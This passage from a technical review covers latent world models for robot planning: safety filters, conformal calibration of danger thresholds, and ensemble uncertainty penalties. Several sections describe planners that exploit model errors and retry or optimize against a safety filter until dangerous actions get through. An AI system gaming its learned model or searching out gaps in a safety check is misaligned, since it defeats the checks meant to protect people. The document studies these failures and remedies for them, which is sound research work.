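This happens only if the temperature does not affect the latent state, the temperature grows, and its effect on safety has no limit. If a is positive, heat escapes and F is finite. If the harm levels off at 0.5 however hot the pan gets, the designer can subtract 0.5 from the barrier. If the temperature slightly affects the setting, a program can infer the temperature from how the setting changes, although a weak effect makes the inference sensitive to noise. When a temperature of 1 changes the setting by only 0.01 per second, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate causes an error of 0.1 in the inferred temperature.

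Mootz and colleagues also prove a general criterion for systems with linear equations of motion. Under some technical conditions, a certificate with a finite margin is possible if and only if safety does not depend on any growing component that the encoder can't detect. A designer who knows the equations can check this before training a policy, but one who doesn't know them can't.

The cartpole, a standard test system in which a cart moves along a track and balances a pole, can also have this problem. Mootz and colleagues consider an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed, which is enough to predict the pole's motion exactly. The track is 4 metres long, and the cart is safe as long as it stays on the track. In two simulated runs, the cart started with different positions and speeds, but the latent states were identical. The cart ran off one end of the track after 1.8 seconds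 in one run, and off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds in the other.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports that a filter on a real robot also failed because it couldn't observe temperature. The robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated, and a filter with only a colour camera failed to do so in 85% of trials. F was finite because the wax couldn't get hotter than the hotplate, but a finite F can still be too large to leave any safety margin.

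Ordinary accuracy would have largely hidden how poorly the colour camera's latent states distinguish safe moments from unsafe ones. A simple classifier using those states labelled 87% of moments correctly, but most moments were safe. When Kim and colleagues gave both classes equal weight, accuracy fell to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also estimated that the colour camera removed about 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while an infrared camera removed 80%.

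The error of the latent model is no better as a guide. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small encoders for the cartpole. For half of them, they added a training term that rewards latent states from which the cart's position can be recovered. They then estimated both margins from simulated runs:

| | Ordinary encoders | Encoders trained to retain the cart's position |
|---|---|---|
| Average model error η | 0.96 | 1.29 |
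| Median estimate of F_max | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders for which the bound leaves a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The better encoders had a slightly higher model error, so choosing encoders by that measure would have missed them. The count of 29 depends on k, which was 4 here. At k = 1, the margin for model error is four times as large, and only 3 of the 30 encoders had a usable safe region. Nearly all the encoders, including the ordinary ones, kept the cart on the track, so they differed mainly in what a designer could prove about them. The estimates are not a certificate, because they come from samples. The encoders also received the true physical state as input, which an encoder that works from images does not have.

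### Setting the threshold from recorded hazards

A designer who can't determine η or F can measure how often a filter lets danger through. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call an action a hazard if the backup policy can't keep the system safe after it. Their filter uses a classifier that gives every proposed action a danger score, and it refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold in four steps:

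1. Collect n hazards that played no part in training the encoder or the classifier.
2. Compute their danger scores.
3. Choose a miss rate α, the share of hazards that the filter may accept, and round α(n + 1) down to a whole number j.
4. Use the j-th lowest score as the threshold.

Suppose the designer has 99 hazards and chooses a miss rate of 5%, so j is 5. The filter accepts a new hazard only if its score is below the fifth-lowest of the 99, and therefore among the five lowest of all 100. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new hazard's score with a recorded one would not change the joint distribution of the scores, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The filter therefore accepts the new hazard with probability at most 5%.

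A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 hazards. With 19, the threshold is the lowest recorded score, and the new hazard scores below it with a probability of at most one in 20. With 18, that limit is one in 19, or 5.3%, and there is no lower score to use as a threshold. A miss rate of 0.1% requires 999 hazards, which is feasible for spilled sweets but not for car crashes.

The bound holds however poor the classifier is. If the danger scores were random numbers, calibration would still keep the miss rate at 5%, but it would do so by setting the threshold so low that the filter also refused about 95% of safe actions. The bound does assume a reliable backup policy, because refusing an action prevents harm only if the backup keeps the system safe.

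The 5% is an average over all the sets of hazards that the designer might have collected. A designer who happens to collect 19 obvious hazards will set the threshold too high. With 19 independent hazards, there is a 14% chance that the filter will miss more than 10% of new ones. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee, in which the miss rate stays below the limit with a stated probability over the calibration data. This requires the scores to be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. It also requires more data. A designer who uses the lowest score as the threshold needs 59 hazards instead of 19 to be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%.

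The bound also applies only to a single decision. If a planner proposes 14 hazards over a robot's lifetime and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one is more likely than not to get through.

### Planners that look for accepted actions

Exchangeability requires new hazards to come from the same source as the recorded ones, but a planner does not choose actions the way the recorded actions were chosen. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filter on random actions and left the extension to planner-proposed actions for future work.

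The guarantee fails most clearly when the planner can react to refusals. Suppose the filter accepts 5% of dangerous shortcuts. If a robot's planner responds to each refusal by trying another version of the shortcut, and the filter's mistakes are independent, the planner has a 64% chance of getting one accepted within 20 attempts. A planner that includes the danger score in its objective would be worse, because it would search directly for hazards with misleadingly low scores. This is the optimizer's curse again, with danger scores in place of estimated values.

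Recalibrating on the planner's own proposals does not solve the problem. The new threshold changes which actions are allowed, and therefore what the planner does, so the new calibration data is out of date as soon as the designer uses it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the same circular problem for robots near people, where changing the robot's policy also changes how pedestrians behave. It proposes updating the policy in repeated rounds, with a form of conformal prediction that tolerates a shift in the data.

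Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control* that a designer who estimates the risk of many policies and deploys the least conservative one that looks safe introduces a bias like the optimizer's curse. Earlier conformal methods could give guarantees for a fixed policy, but those guarantees no longer hold if the designer uses the methods' output to choose the policy.

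The remedy limits how far a new policy may depart from one that is known to be safe. It caps the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the safe one. If no action has a ratio above 10, the new policy's failure rate in a single decision is at most ten times that of the safe policy. The method uses a finer estimate of the new policy's risk, which it gets by reweighting recorded outcomes of the safe policy by these ratios. It starts from the most cautious cap and raises it for as long as the estimated risk, with a correction for the limited data, stays within the tolerance. When the policy is in use, the program discards some of the proposed actions at random so that the ratios for the actions it takes stay within the cap.

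The method requires the designer to know exactly how the policy's choices have changed, but not how the world will respond to them. This limits its use with planners. CEM returns an action sequence without the probability of choosing it, so there is no ratio to cap. The ratios also multiply over a sequence of decisions, so a cap of 1.1 per action permits a ratio of about 117 after 50 actions. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on medical question answering, choosing which data to collect and designing biological molecules, none of which involves controlling a robot.

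### Safe actions that a filter has to refuse

Conformal calibration controls the miss rate but does not limit how many safe actions the filter rejects. If a safe state and a dangerous state share a latent vector, the filter has to treat them alike, and a filter with a low miss rate will usually reject both.

Counting such cases directly is impractical because two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent vector. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If 1,000 recorded actions are safe and 440 of them lie in cells that also contain a hazard, the overlap is 44%.

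To stop every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every action in each cell that contains a hazard, including the safe ones. Refusing only those cells is enough, so the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse is equal to the overlap.

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands at a random place in the maze. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, and only the images show the block. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. The designs differ in how they use the recorded safety labels:

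- The first trains the world model without the labels and then trains a classifier on its latent states.
- The second adds the labels to the training of the world model.
- The third leaves the world model alone and trains a separate encoder for the filter, using only the labels.

They calibrated all three filters to a miss rate of 2%. The results were as follows:

| | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
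|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals that the planner reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but about 48% of its runs ended in a collision. The first two filters prevented most collisions, partly by stopping the ball altogether, which happened in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal. The separate encoder's filter allowed a few more collisions, nearly all with walls.

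The world model had discarded almost all information about the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The separate encoder's filter was correct in both scenes for 86% of the pairs. The ordinary world model's filter was correct in both scenes for none of the pairs, and adding the labels to the world model's training raised the figure to only 10%. Mootz and colleagues cite a finding that an encoder trained to predict its own next latent state can do so while discarding every unstable component of the system. An unstable component made certification impossible for the overheating pan.

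The conformal bound also depends on the mix of hazards. The first filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, in line with its target, but 15% of those caused by the block. The average stayed low because most hazards in the recordings involved the maze walls, which the filter can recognize from the ball's position. A planner that often took routes close to the block would face a miss rate nearer to 15%.

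The overlap only roughly predicts how a real filter will behave. It depends on the size of the cells, and with twice as many latent cells it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate encoder. A trained classifier can also separate safe and dangerous actions within a cell, which is how the first filter could refuse only 30% of safe actions when the overlap was 96%. Refusals also depend on more than how much information the latent state contains. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on the full physical state, including the block's position, it refused 26% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder. At a miss rate of 20%, each of the three designs refused about 4% of safe actions, so the choice of encoder matters most when the designer can tolerate few misses.

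## Experiments in which planners exploit model errors

Almost every learned model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but this causes harm only if a planner chooses the overrated policy. To measure how often that happens, researchers have a planner choose a policy using a learned model, then run that policy in a simulator that supplies the true outcome.

### Early cases

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish in flight. These strategies relied on errors in the model, so they did not work in the real game.

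A setting called the temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes training an agent at a temperature of 0.1, where the model is almost deterministic. The monsters in the learned game then never shot, whatever the agent did. The agent usually got the maximum score of 2,100 in the learned game but did worse than random play in the real one. A higher temperature makes the learned game less realistic but harder to exploit, because the agent can't rely on the same mistake happening every time.

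In 2019, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues observed a planner exploiting model errors within a single search. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports that in one of these 2019 experiments, the true return fell over successive rounds of planning while the predicted return stayed high.

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) ran the same planner on five simulated machines, using either learned models or the simulator as its model. On four machines, the planner earned only slightly less reward with learned models than with the simulator. However, with learned models it often predicted more reward than it got, which rarely happened with the simulator.

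Tasks in which two moving bodies touch were especially prone to exploitation of model errors. In one, the machine swings a ball on a string into a cup, and the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions correctly for ordinary action sequences, but the planner found sequences for which it didn't. On the fifth machine, a humanoid, the planner found actions that made the body float in mid-air in the model, and no learned model was good enough to control the humanoid.

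Lutter and colleagues also found that a model's average prediction error poorly predicted how well it worked for planning. When they trained models to predict further ahead, the error kept falling even after the reward had started to drop. For the ball and cup, only models with coarse time steps led to a high reward, although their error was about ten times as large.

### A search that gets worse

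Benchmarks usually report whether a planner reaches its goal by the end of an episode with replanning, which doesn't show how each search went. Tian and colleagues tested single searches with publicly released latent models. In the standard setting, CEM samples 300 action sequences from a bell curve in each round, refits the curve to the best 30, and returns the curve's mean as its plan after 30 rounds. They executed this mean after every round, always from the same starting state. They recorded the cost the model predicted and the true cost, calculated by applying the same formula to the simulator's final image.

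Tian and colleagues' clearest case is DINO-WM on the Wall task, where an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. The success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling through round 30, while the true cost rose after round 11. On every problem where they could compare an earlier plan that worked with a final plan that failed, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

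Model error had more influence on the choice of plan as the search went on. At round 10, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. At round 20, only 44% did. This is probably because the early rounds eliminate clearly bad plans, and the remaining ones differ so little that errors determine how they rank.

Tian and colleagues then measured how often this happens for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The loss rate below is the share, among problems solved in at least one round, that the final plan fails to solve. LeWM and JEPA-WM are other latent models. MPPI is a planner that averages all sampled action sequences, giving more weight to those with low predicted cost.

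| Task | Planner and world model | Loss rate | Solved problems lost by the final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube (moving a cube with an arm) | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
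| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom (another door task) | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include all three models and both planners. Some of the low rates are based on few problems. For example, a planner with a true loss rate of 6% would have about a 6% chance of losing none of 46 problems.

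### Wrong labels in the Wall data

DINO-WM with CEM lost 52% of solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T. Tian and colleagues traced the losses on Wall to an error in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half of the actual change in position. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

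When Tian and colleagues briefly retrained the model on corrected positions, the loss rate fell to 5% and the success rate rose from 39% to 82%. The same retraining with the original labels gave a success rate of only 42% on a subset of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training. The model's error on held-out recordings had looked normal, presumably because those recordings contained the same mistake.

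Four of the seven high loss rates come from Wall, so the thirteen combinations may make latent models in general look worse than they are. The other three come from Cube and Reacher. In TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues corrected some internal statistics of LeWM, which cut its held-out error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the loss rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### Overrated plans look normal to the model

A planner could discard overrated plans if it could recognize them. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round. Each number is the probability that a failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a working one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

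| Warning score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Size of the largest action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range in the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the model's prediction, and the planner has already selected plans whose predicted end state resembles the goal. The goal is an ordinary image, so the predicted end state looks ordinary too. The predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image for all but one of the overrated plans on Wall and for 95% of those on Cube.

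Limiting the actions does not solve the problem either. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, note that minimizing latent distance alone does not keep a plan near the recorded data, and they partly address this by forcing actions into the permitted range. Tian and colleagues tested a similar limit by clipping every sampled action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this lowered the loss rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of actions had been out of range, the loss rate stayed at 16% because the planner combined in-range actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Clipping also reduced the success rate from 64% to 61% on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom.

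Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report much better detection. They trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and describe three kinds of hallucination, meaning predictions that look plausible but are wrong:

- The encoder misreads the scene, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze with one from the training data.
- The model ignores the action and predicts the same future whatever the machine does.
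- A longer prediction includes an impossible event, such as a ball returning to play after a point in the game *Pong*.

All three were most common where data was sparse. Hansen and Wang tested three warning signals on 9,000 held-out sequences. The first turns a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image back into a latent state and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction shifts while the model refines it from random noise, and the third compares predictions that start from different noise. Each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with the actual prediction error.

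This is consistent with the near-chance scores on Wall and Cube. Hansen and Wang tested recorded sequences, which nobody had selected for their predicted outcome, whereas the plans in the other experiment had gone through up to 30 rounds of such selection. A signal that works on recordings can therefore fail on a planner's output.

### Prediction errors and badly chosen objectives

A plan with a low predicted cost can fail for reasons other than a wrong prediction. In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) tested a small learned planner on Push-T with two versions of LeWM. In eight scenes, Chen replayed the same first ten commands, then let the planner refine its next decision for 4, 8 or 12 rounds. The planner succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 rounds, 8 with 8 rounds and 7 with 12 rounds. Both extra failures occurred in the same scene. In one, going from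 4 to 8 rounds lowered the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 but turned a success into a failure. Chen lists wrong predictions, a misleading distance measure and later decisions among the possible causes, and concludes that one scene isn't enough to choose between them.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, devised a test that can distinguish some of these causes on tasks where an action sequence that works is already known. They call a failure a search failure if the model assigns this known solution a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, because the planner would have chosen the solution had the search found it. They call it a scoring failure if at least one candidate the planner tried has an equal or lower cost than the known solution.

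On Push-T, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of tasks in which a simulated arm handles objects, all 67 were scoring failures. To test whether the cost formula caused the scoring failures, Jia and colleagues applied it to the real final images, and it gave successful plans a lower cost than failed ones 94% of the time. It did so only 54% of the time on the predicted images, barely better than chance, which showed that the fault lay in the predictions rather than the formula.

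Searching more helped only when the search itself caused the failures. A search four times as large raised DINO-WM's successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. The type of failure also depends on the model's accuracy. When Jia and colleagues stored each number in DINO-WM's predictor with only 6 bits and changed nothing else, the share of scoring failures on Push-T rose from 22% to 80%.

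They also prove a bound that resembles the optimizer's curse. If a planner chooses from a fixed list of N candidates whose errors average zero and have scale σ, the true cost of its choice exceeds the lowest available by at most 2σ√(2 ln N) on average. This is 8.5σ for 9,000 candidates and 9.2σ for 36,000, so quadrupling the list barely loosens the bound. But CEM's list is not fixed. It samples new candidates around those that scored best earlier, which can move the search further into a region where the model is too optimistic.

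For DINO-WM on Wall, Jia and colleagues classify 19 of 25 failures as search failures, while Tian and colleagues blame overrated plans. Both descriptions can fit the same failure. Suppose a working plan from an early round has a predicted cost of 0.3, the failing final plan has 0.2, and a cleaner route through the door, which the planner never tried, has 0.1. The final plan is overrated because its predicted cost is lower than that of a plan that works, but the search also failed because it missed a route with an even lower predicted cost. A longer search therefore won't necessarily fix a search failure. The two groups also used different problems. CEM solved 61% of those used by Jia and colleagues and 39% of those used by Tian and colleagues, and on the latter a longer search made the results worse.

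Other failures come from the objective, as when latent distance was a poor objective for CEM in Sommer and Schilling's two-room world. Changing the objective while keeping the model can identify such failures, as in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026). There, an agent that uses plain latent distance stops near a wall, while one that uses an objective based on what it can reach goes through the door.

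*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, by Vesessook and Yang, reports that planners can fail when they score a different part of the plan from the part they carry out. For example, a planner might look 25 steps ahead but replan after 5. If its cost measures only the distance to the goal at step 25, it scores a point that the current plan will never reach. Scoring the end of the executed part instead fixed the failures on Push-T and TwoRoom. In a harder navigation task, where moving straight towards the goal is misleading, planning with the best latent cost succeeded in only 26.5% of trials. Methods that gave the planner intermediate waypoints succeeded in 79% to 93%.

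A tighter bound on model error would not have prevented these failures. They also make world models harder to evaluate, because a low success rate may be poor evidence about the model.

### Measurements that require a simulator

Tian and colleagues executed a plan after each of 30 rounds on 148 problems. This took 4,440 runs, and every run for a given problem started from exactly the same state. Jia and colleagues executed 115,200 candidate plans for 64 tasks. This would be impractical on a physical robot, because nobody can return it to exactly the same state thousands of times. Without those runs, the researchers would have known that a final plan failed but not that the plan from 19 rounds earlier was better.

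Failure in these simulated tasks usually means missing a goal, such as leaving a block at the wrong angle, so the 52% loss rate doesn't measure how often accidents happen. A plan can also reach its goal but be unsafe along the way. The planner's objective had no term for danger, so the experiments don't show how often a planner with such a term would underestimate a risk.

The models were also usually trained on data from the same simulator used to test them. A physical robot adds sensor noise, wear and surroundings that the recordings don't contain. Jia and colleagues came closer to this situation by taking two models trained on recordings of real robots and testing them in a simulated kitchen. All the failures were scoring failures, but the tasks were easy. Standing still solved 69 of the 90 tasks, while the planner solved 75 with one model and 80 with the other.

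### Reading the actions back from the prediction

The repair that Tian and colleagues propose checks whether a plan's actions match the movement that the model predicts for them. A small network learns from recorded transitions to infer what the machine did between two consecutive latent states. During planning, the program applies this network to the predicted states and adds a penalty for any mismatch:

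score = predicted cost + λ × average of (planned action − action read back)².

The weight λ is set so that the two terms affect the ranking about equally. Each prediction in these models covers a block of five actions, and many different blocks lead to the same next state, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. If a plan calls for a total movement of 8 units but its predicted states look like those that followed movements of 4 units in the recordings, the squared mismatch is 16. The planner will tend to choose a plan whose actions and predicted states agree instead.

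On Wall, the check raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 39% to 76% and lowered the loss rate from 52% to 10%. Stopping CEM at its best round would have given a success rate of 56%, and penalizing disagreement among several models gave 61%. On Cube, the check raised the success rate from 64% to 79%. The largest gain in success rate was for JEPA-WM with MPPI on Wall, from 56% to 94%. The check added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

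Planners that rarely lose solved problems did not benefit significantly, and some got worse. JEPA-WM's success rate fell from 67% to 52% on Push-T, and DINO-WM's from 100% to 92% in PointMaze. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest first measuring a planner's loss rate on about 50 problems, and leaving the planner unchanged if the rate is low.

The check doesn't remove the incentive to exploit errors. When the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, the success rate on Wall fell from 76% to 65%. The penalty, like the world model, comes from a trained network, so a longer search may be finding plans that both networks misjudge.

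### Staying close to known behaviour

A planner can also avoid model errors by considering only actions similar to those of a trusted policy. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot arms that already have a trained policy. A monitor estimates whether the policy is still making progress. If it isn't, CEM samples variations on the policy's own proposal, mainly in directions in which the recorded actions vary. The robot carries out the first few steps of the best variation, and then the policy takes over again.

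Adding the planner to the policy raised the success rate in 3,000 simulated trials from 72.6% to 81.5%. The planner rescued 369 trials but spoiled 102 that the policy would have completed. A real arm that had to open a lunchbox succeeded in 40% of 120 trials with the policy alone and in 60% of 50 trials with the planner's help. In one task, the model predicted success for grasps of a thin wine bottle that then failed in the simulator, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. Crosby and colleagues say that sampling variations based on recorded actions reduces the exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it. When they used generic smooth variations instead, the success rate on four tasks fell from 80.9% to 76.2%.

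When a model is unreliable, planning without it can work better. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 recorded action sequences in which the hand started and ended in similar positions. Executing the average of these sequences, without a model, solved 127 tasks, while using a model to pick one of the 30 solved at most 87. Averaging depends on knowing where the hand should end up, and without that information it solved only 13 tasks. It also fails when the path has to be precise. On Wall, it solved 3 of 64 problems because the recorded agents passed through the door at different times. Starting CEM's search from recorded sequences solved 59, compared with 39 for ordinary CEM.

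### Replanning and collecting new data

Replanning limits how long a machine follows an overrated plan. In tests by Tian and colleagues, it raised CEM's success rate from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. On Wall, the rate rose from 39% to 88%, but the standard replanning procedure for that task also stops each search after ten rounds, before the plans deteriorate. With this shorter search, the first plan alone succeeded 54% of the time, so a good part of the gain came from searching less. Combining replanning with the check on actions raised the success rate on Cube further, to 81%.

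A more direct remedy is to correct the model where it is wrong. Hansen and Wang used one of their warning signals to decide which data to collect. Their program imagines several trajectories, executes the one with the highest warning signal and adds the outcome to the training data. They tested this on ten tasks that the model had never seen, measuring how well a CEM planner did afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1:

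| Data added (50 trajectories per task) | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Trajectories with the highest warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

Random actions without a planner scored 0.118. Training on data from random actions made the model's predictions far more accurate on these tasks, but the planner's score fell. This is another case in which lower prediction error did not mean better planning. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

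Like Kearns and Singh's algorithm, this method deliberately sends the machine to places where its model is least reliable. This does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot would need separate protection while exploring, such as a backup controller.

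## Experiments on ensembles as a warning of model error

A common way to look for errors in a model is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. The networks should disagree most where data is scarce. Researchers have used this ensemble disagreement to penalize plans, cut predictions short and decide which data to collect. A safety guarantee could rely on this disagreement only if it reliably rose with the model's actual error.

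### How to read an ensemble

An ensemble for this purpose often has about five networks, which differ in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the training data. Network i outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each component of the next state. For one component and N networks whose means average μ̄,

average variance = (σ₁² + … + σ_N²) / N,

disagreement = ((μ₁ − μ̄)² + … + (μ_N − μ̄)²) / N.

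The average of the networks' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty from gusts of wind. The variance of their mean predictions measures their disagreement and estimates epistemic uncertainty. The sum of the two is the variance of a prediction drawn from a randomly chosen network.

Suppose five networks predict that a gripper will stop at 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 mm, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The average variance is 1 and the disagreement is 2. If the gripper actually stops at 310 mm, the average squared error of the five predictions is 102. For any ensemble, this error splits into two parts:

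average squared error = disagreement + (μ̄ − actual position)².

Here the parts are 2 and 100. The second part can't be negative, so the disagreement is a lower limit on the average squared error. On a machine without noise, large disagreement therefore proves that some of the networks are wrong. But all five can be wrong in the same direction and still agree closely, so disagreement can't supply the upper limit on error that a safety proof needs.

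### Averaging and short predictions

PETS, the model of physical states from 2018, scores each candidate action sequence by its average return over several predicted trajectories, drawing next states from different networks in its ensemble. Suppose four of five networks predict that the robot beside the ledge will complete its route, for a return of 1, while the fifth predicts a fall, for a return of −50. The average is −9.2, so the planner rejects the route. It gets this warning only if at least one network predicts the fall. Disagreement that doesn't affect the return, such as over how far the robot's arms swing, doesn't change the score.

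Janner, Fu, Zhang and Levine proposed a different precaution in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). Their method, MBPO, starts its imagined trajectories from recorded states and stops them after a few steps, before errors can build up. A critic estimates the return after the last step. MBPO trains seven networks and keeps the five that do best on held-out data. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues observe that later methods adopted these numbers although nobody had justified them.

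MBPO was designed for agents that keep collecting data. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, so no new experience corrects the model. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) first tried MBPO unchanged on two offline tasks. It did much better than a leading model-free method, even with a single network in place of the ensemble. They still expected policies to exploit the model far from the recorded data, so they added a penalty for uncertainty.

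### MOPO's theorem and MOPO's penalty

MOPO subtracts λu(s, a) from the reward for taking action a in state s, where u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error there. Yu and colleagues prove that the value of any policy under the true model is at least its penalized value under the learned one:

J(π) under P ≥ average of Σ γᵗ (R(s, a) − λu(s, a)) under P̂.

The condition is that u(s, a) is at least the true error of P̂ for every state and action. If the error is total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ = γ/(1 − γ) is large enough.

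The proof resembles that of the simulation lemma. The gap between a policy's values in the learned model and in the real environment is γ times a discounted sum, along the trajectories that the model predicts, of the error in the average value of the next state. Each error is at most u(s, a)/(1 − γ), so replacing the errors with these limits and subtracting the result from the policy's value in the model gives the bound. The simulation lemma uses δ, the worst error anywhere, at every step, whereas MOPO counts errors only where the model predicts the policy will go.

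It also follows that the policy with the highest penalized value falls short of any other policy π by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of u along π's predicted trajectories. The planner can therefore do nearly as well as good policies that stay where the model is accurate, but the bound is loose for policies that go elsewhere.

The penalties are large. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, when the highest possible reward is 1. If the model had that error everywhere, no policy could have a guaranteed value above 1, when the highest possible value is 100.

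Nobody can compute the distance to an unknown true model, so the implementation by Yu and colleagues uses a heuristic for u based on the variance that the networks predict. Lu and colleagues write this heuristic as maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖, where Σᵢ contains the spread that network i predicts for each component of the next state. It is the largest noise that any network predicts, and it does not depend on the differences between the networks' means.

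The theorem doesn't cover this substitute. Suppose every network predicts that the gripper will stop at 300 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, but it stops at 310 mm with the same noise. The two bell curves hardly overlap, so the total variation distance is almost exactly 1, but the penalty reflects only the 1 mm standard deviation. Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because a network can predict an even smaller spread around the wrong position. A drone in a gusty courtyard, on the other hand, would incur a large penalty even if its model were exact.

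Disagreement would not satisfy the condition for u either, because it can be far below the actual error. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the original work gives no specific, provably correct penalty, but argues that one is possible in principle. For state-action pairs that the data does not cover, the penalty would have to be about as large as the highest possible value of a policy. In the example above, that is around 100, which would practically forbid any action without a precedent in the recordings.

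### Halting in unfamiliar states

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues used a stricter method in *MOReL* (2020). They divide state-action pairs into known and unknown according to how accurate the model is on them. They then modify the model so that every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can't leave and which brings a large negative reward. The planner searches for the best policy in this pessimistic model.

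According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), the accompanying performance bound depends on how closely the starting states in the data resemble the real ones, how accurate the model is on the known pairs, and how rarely or how late the best policy reaches an unknown pair. As with MOPO, the theory uses the total variation distance to the true model. The practical version, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, marks a pair as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold, so a pair counts as known if all the networks make the same mistake.

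Yu and colleagues prefer their softer penalty because it lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and return to familiar states. This is useful for a runner that must get through an awkward stride to reach a faster gait, but it could be fatal beside a ledge, because a high enough reward at the end of the route outweighs any finite penalty on the way.

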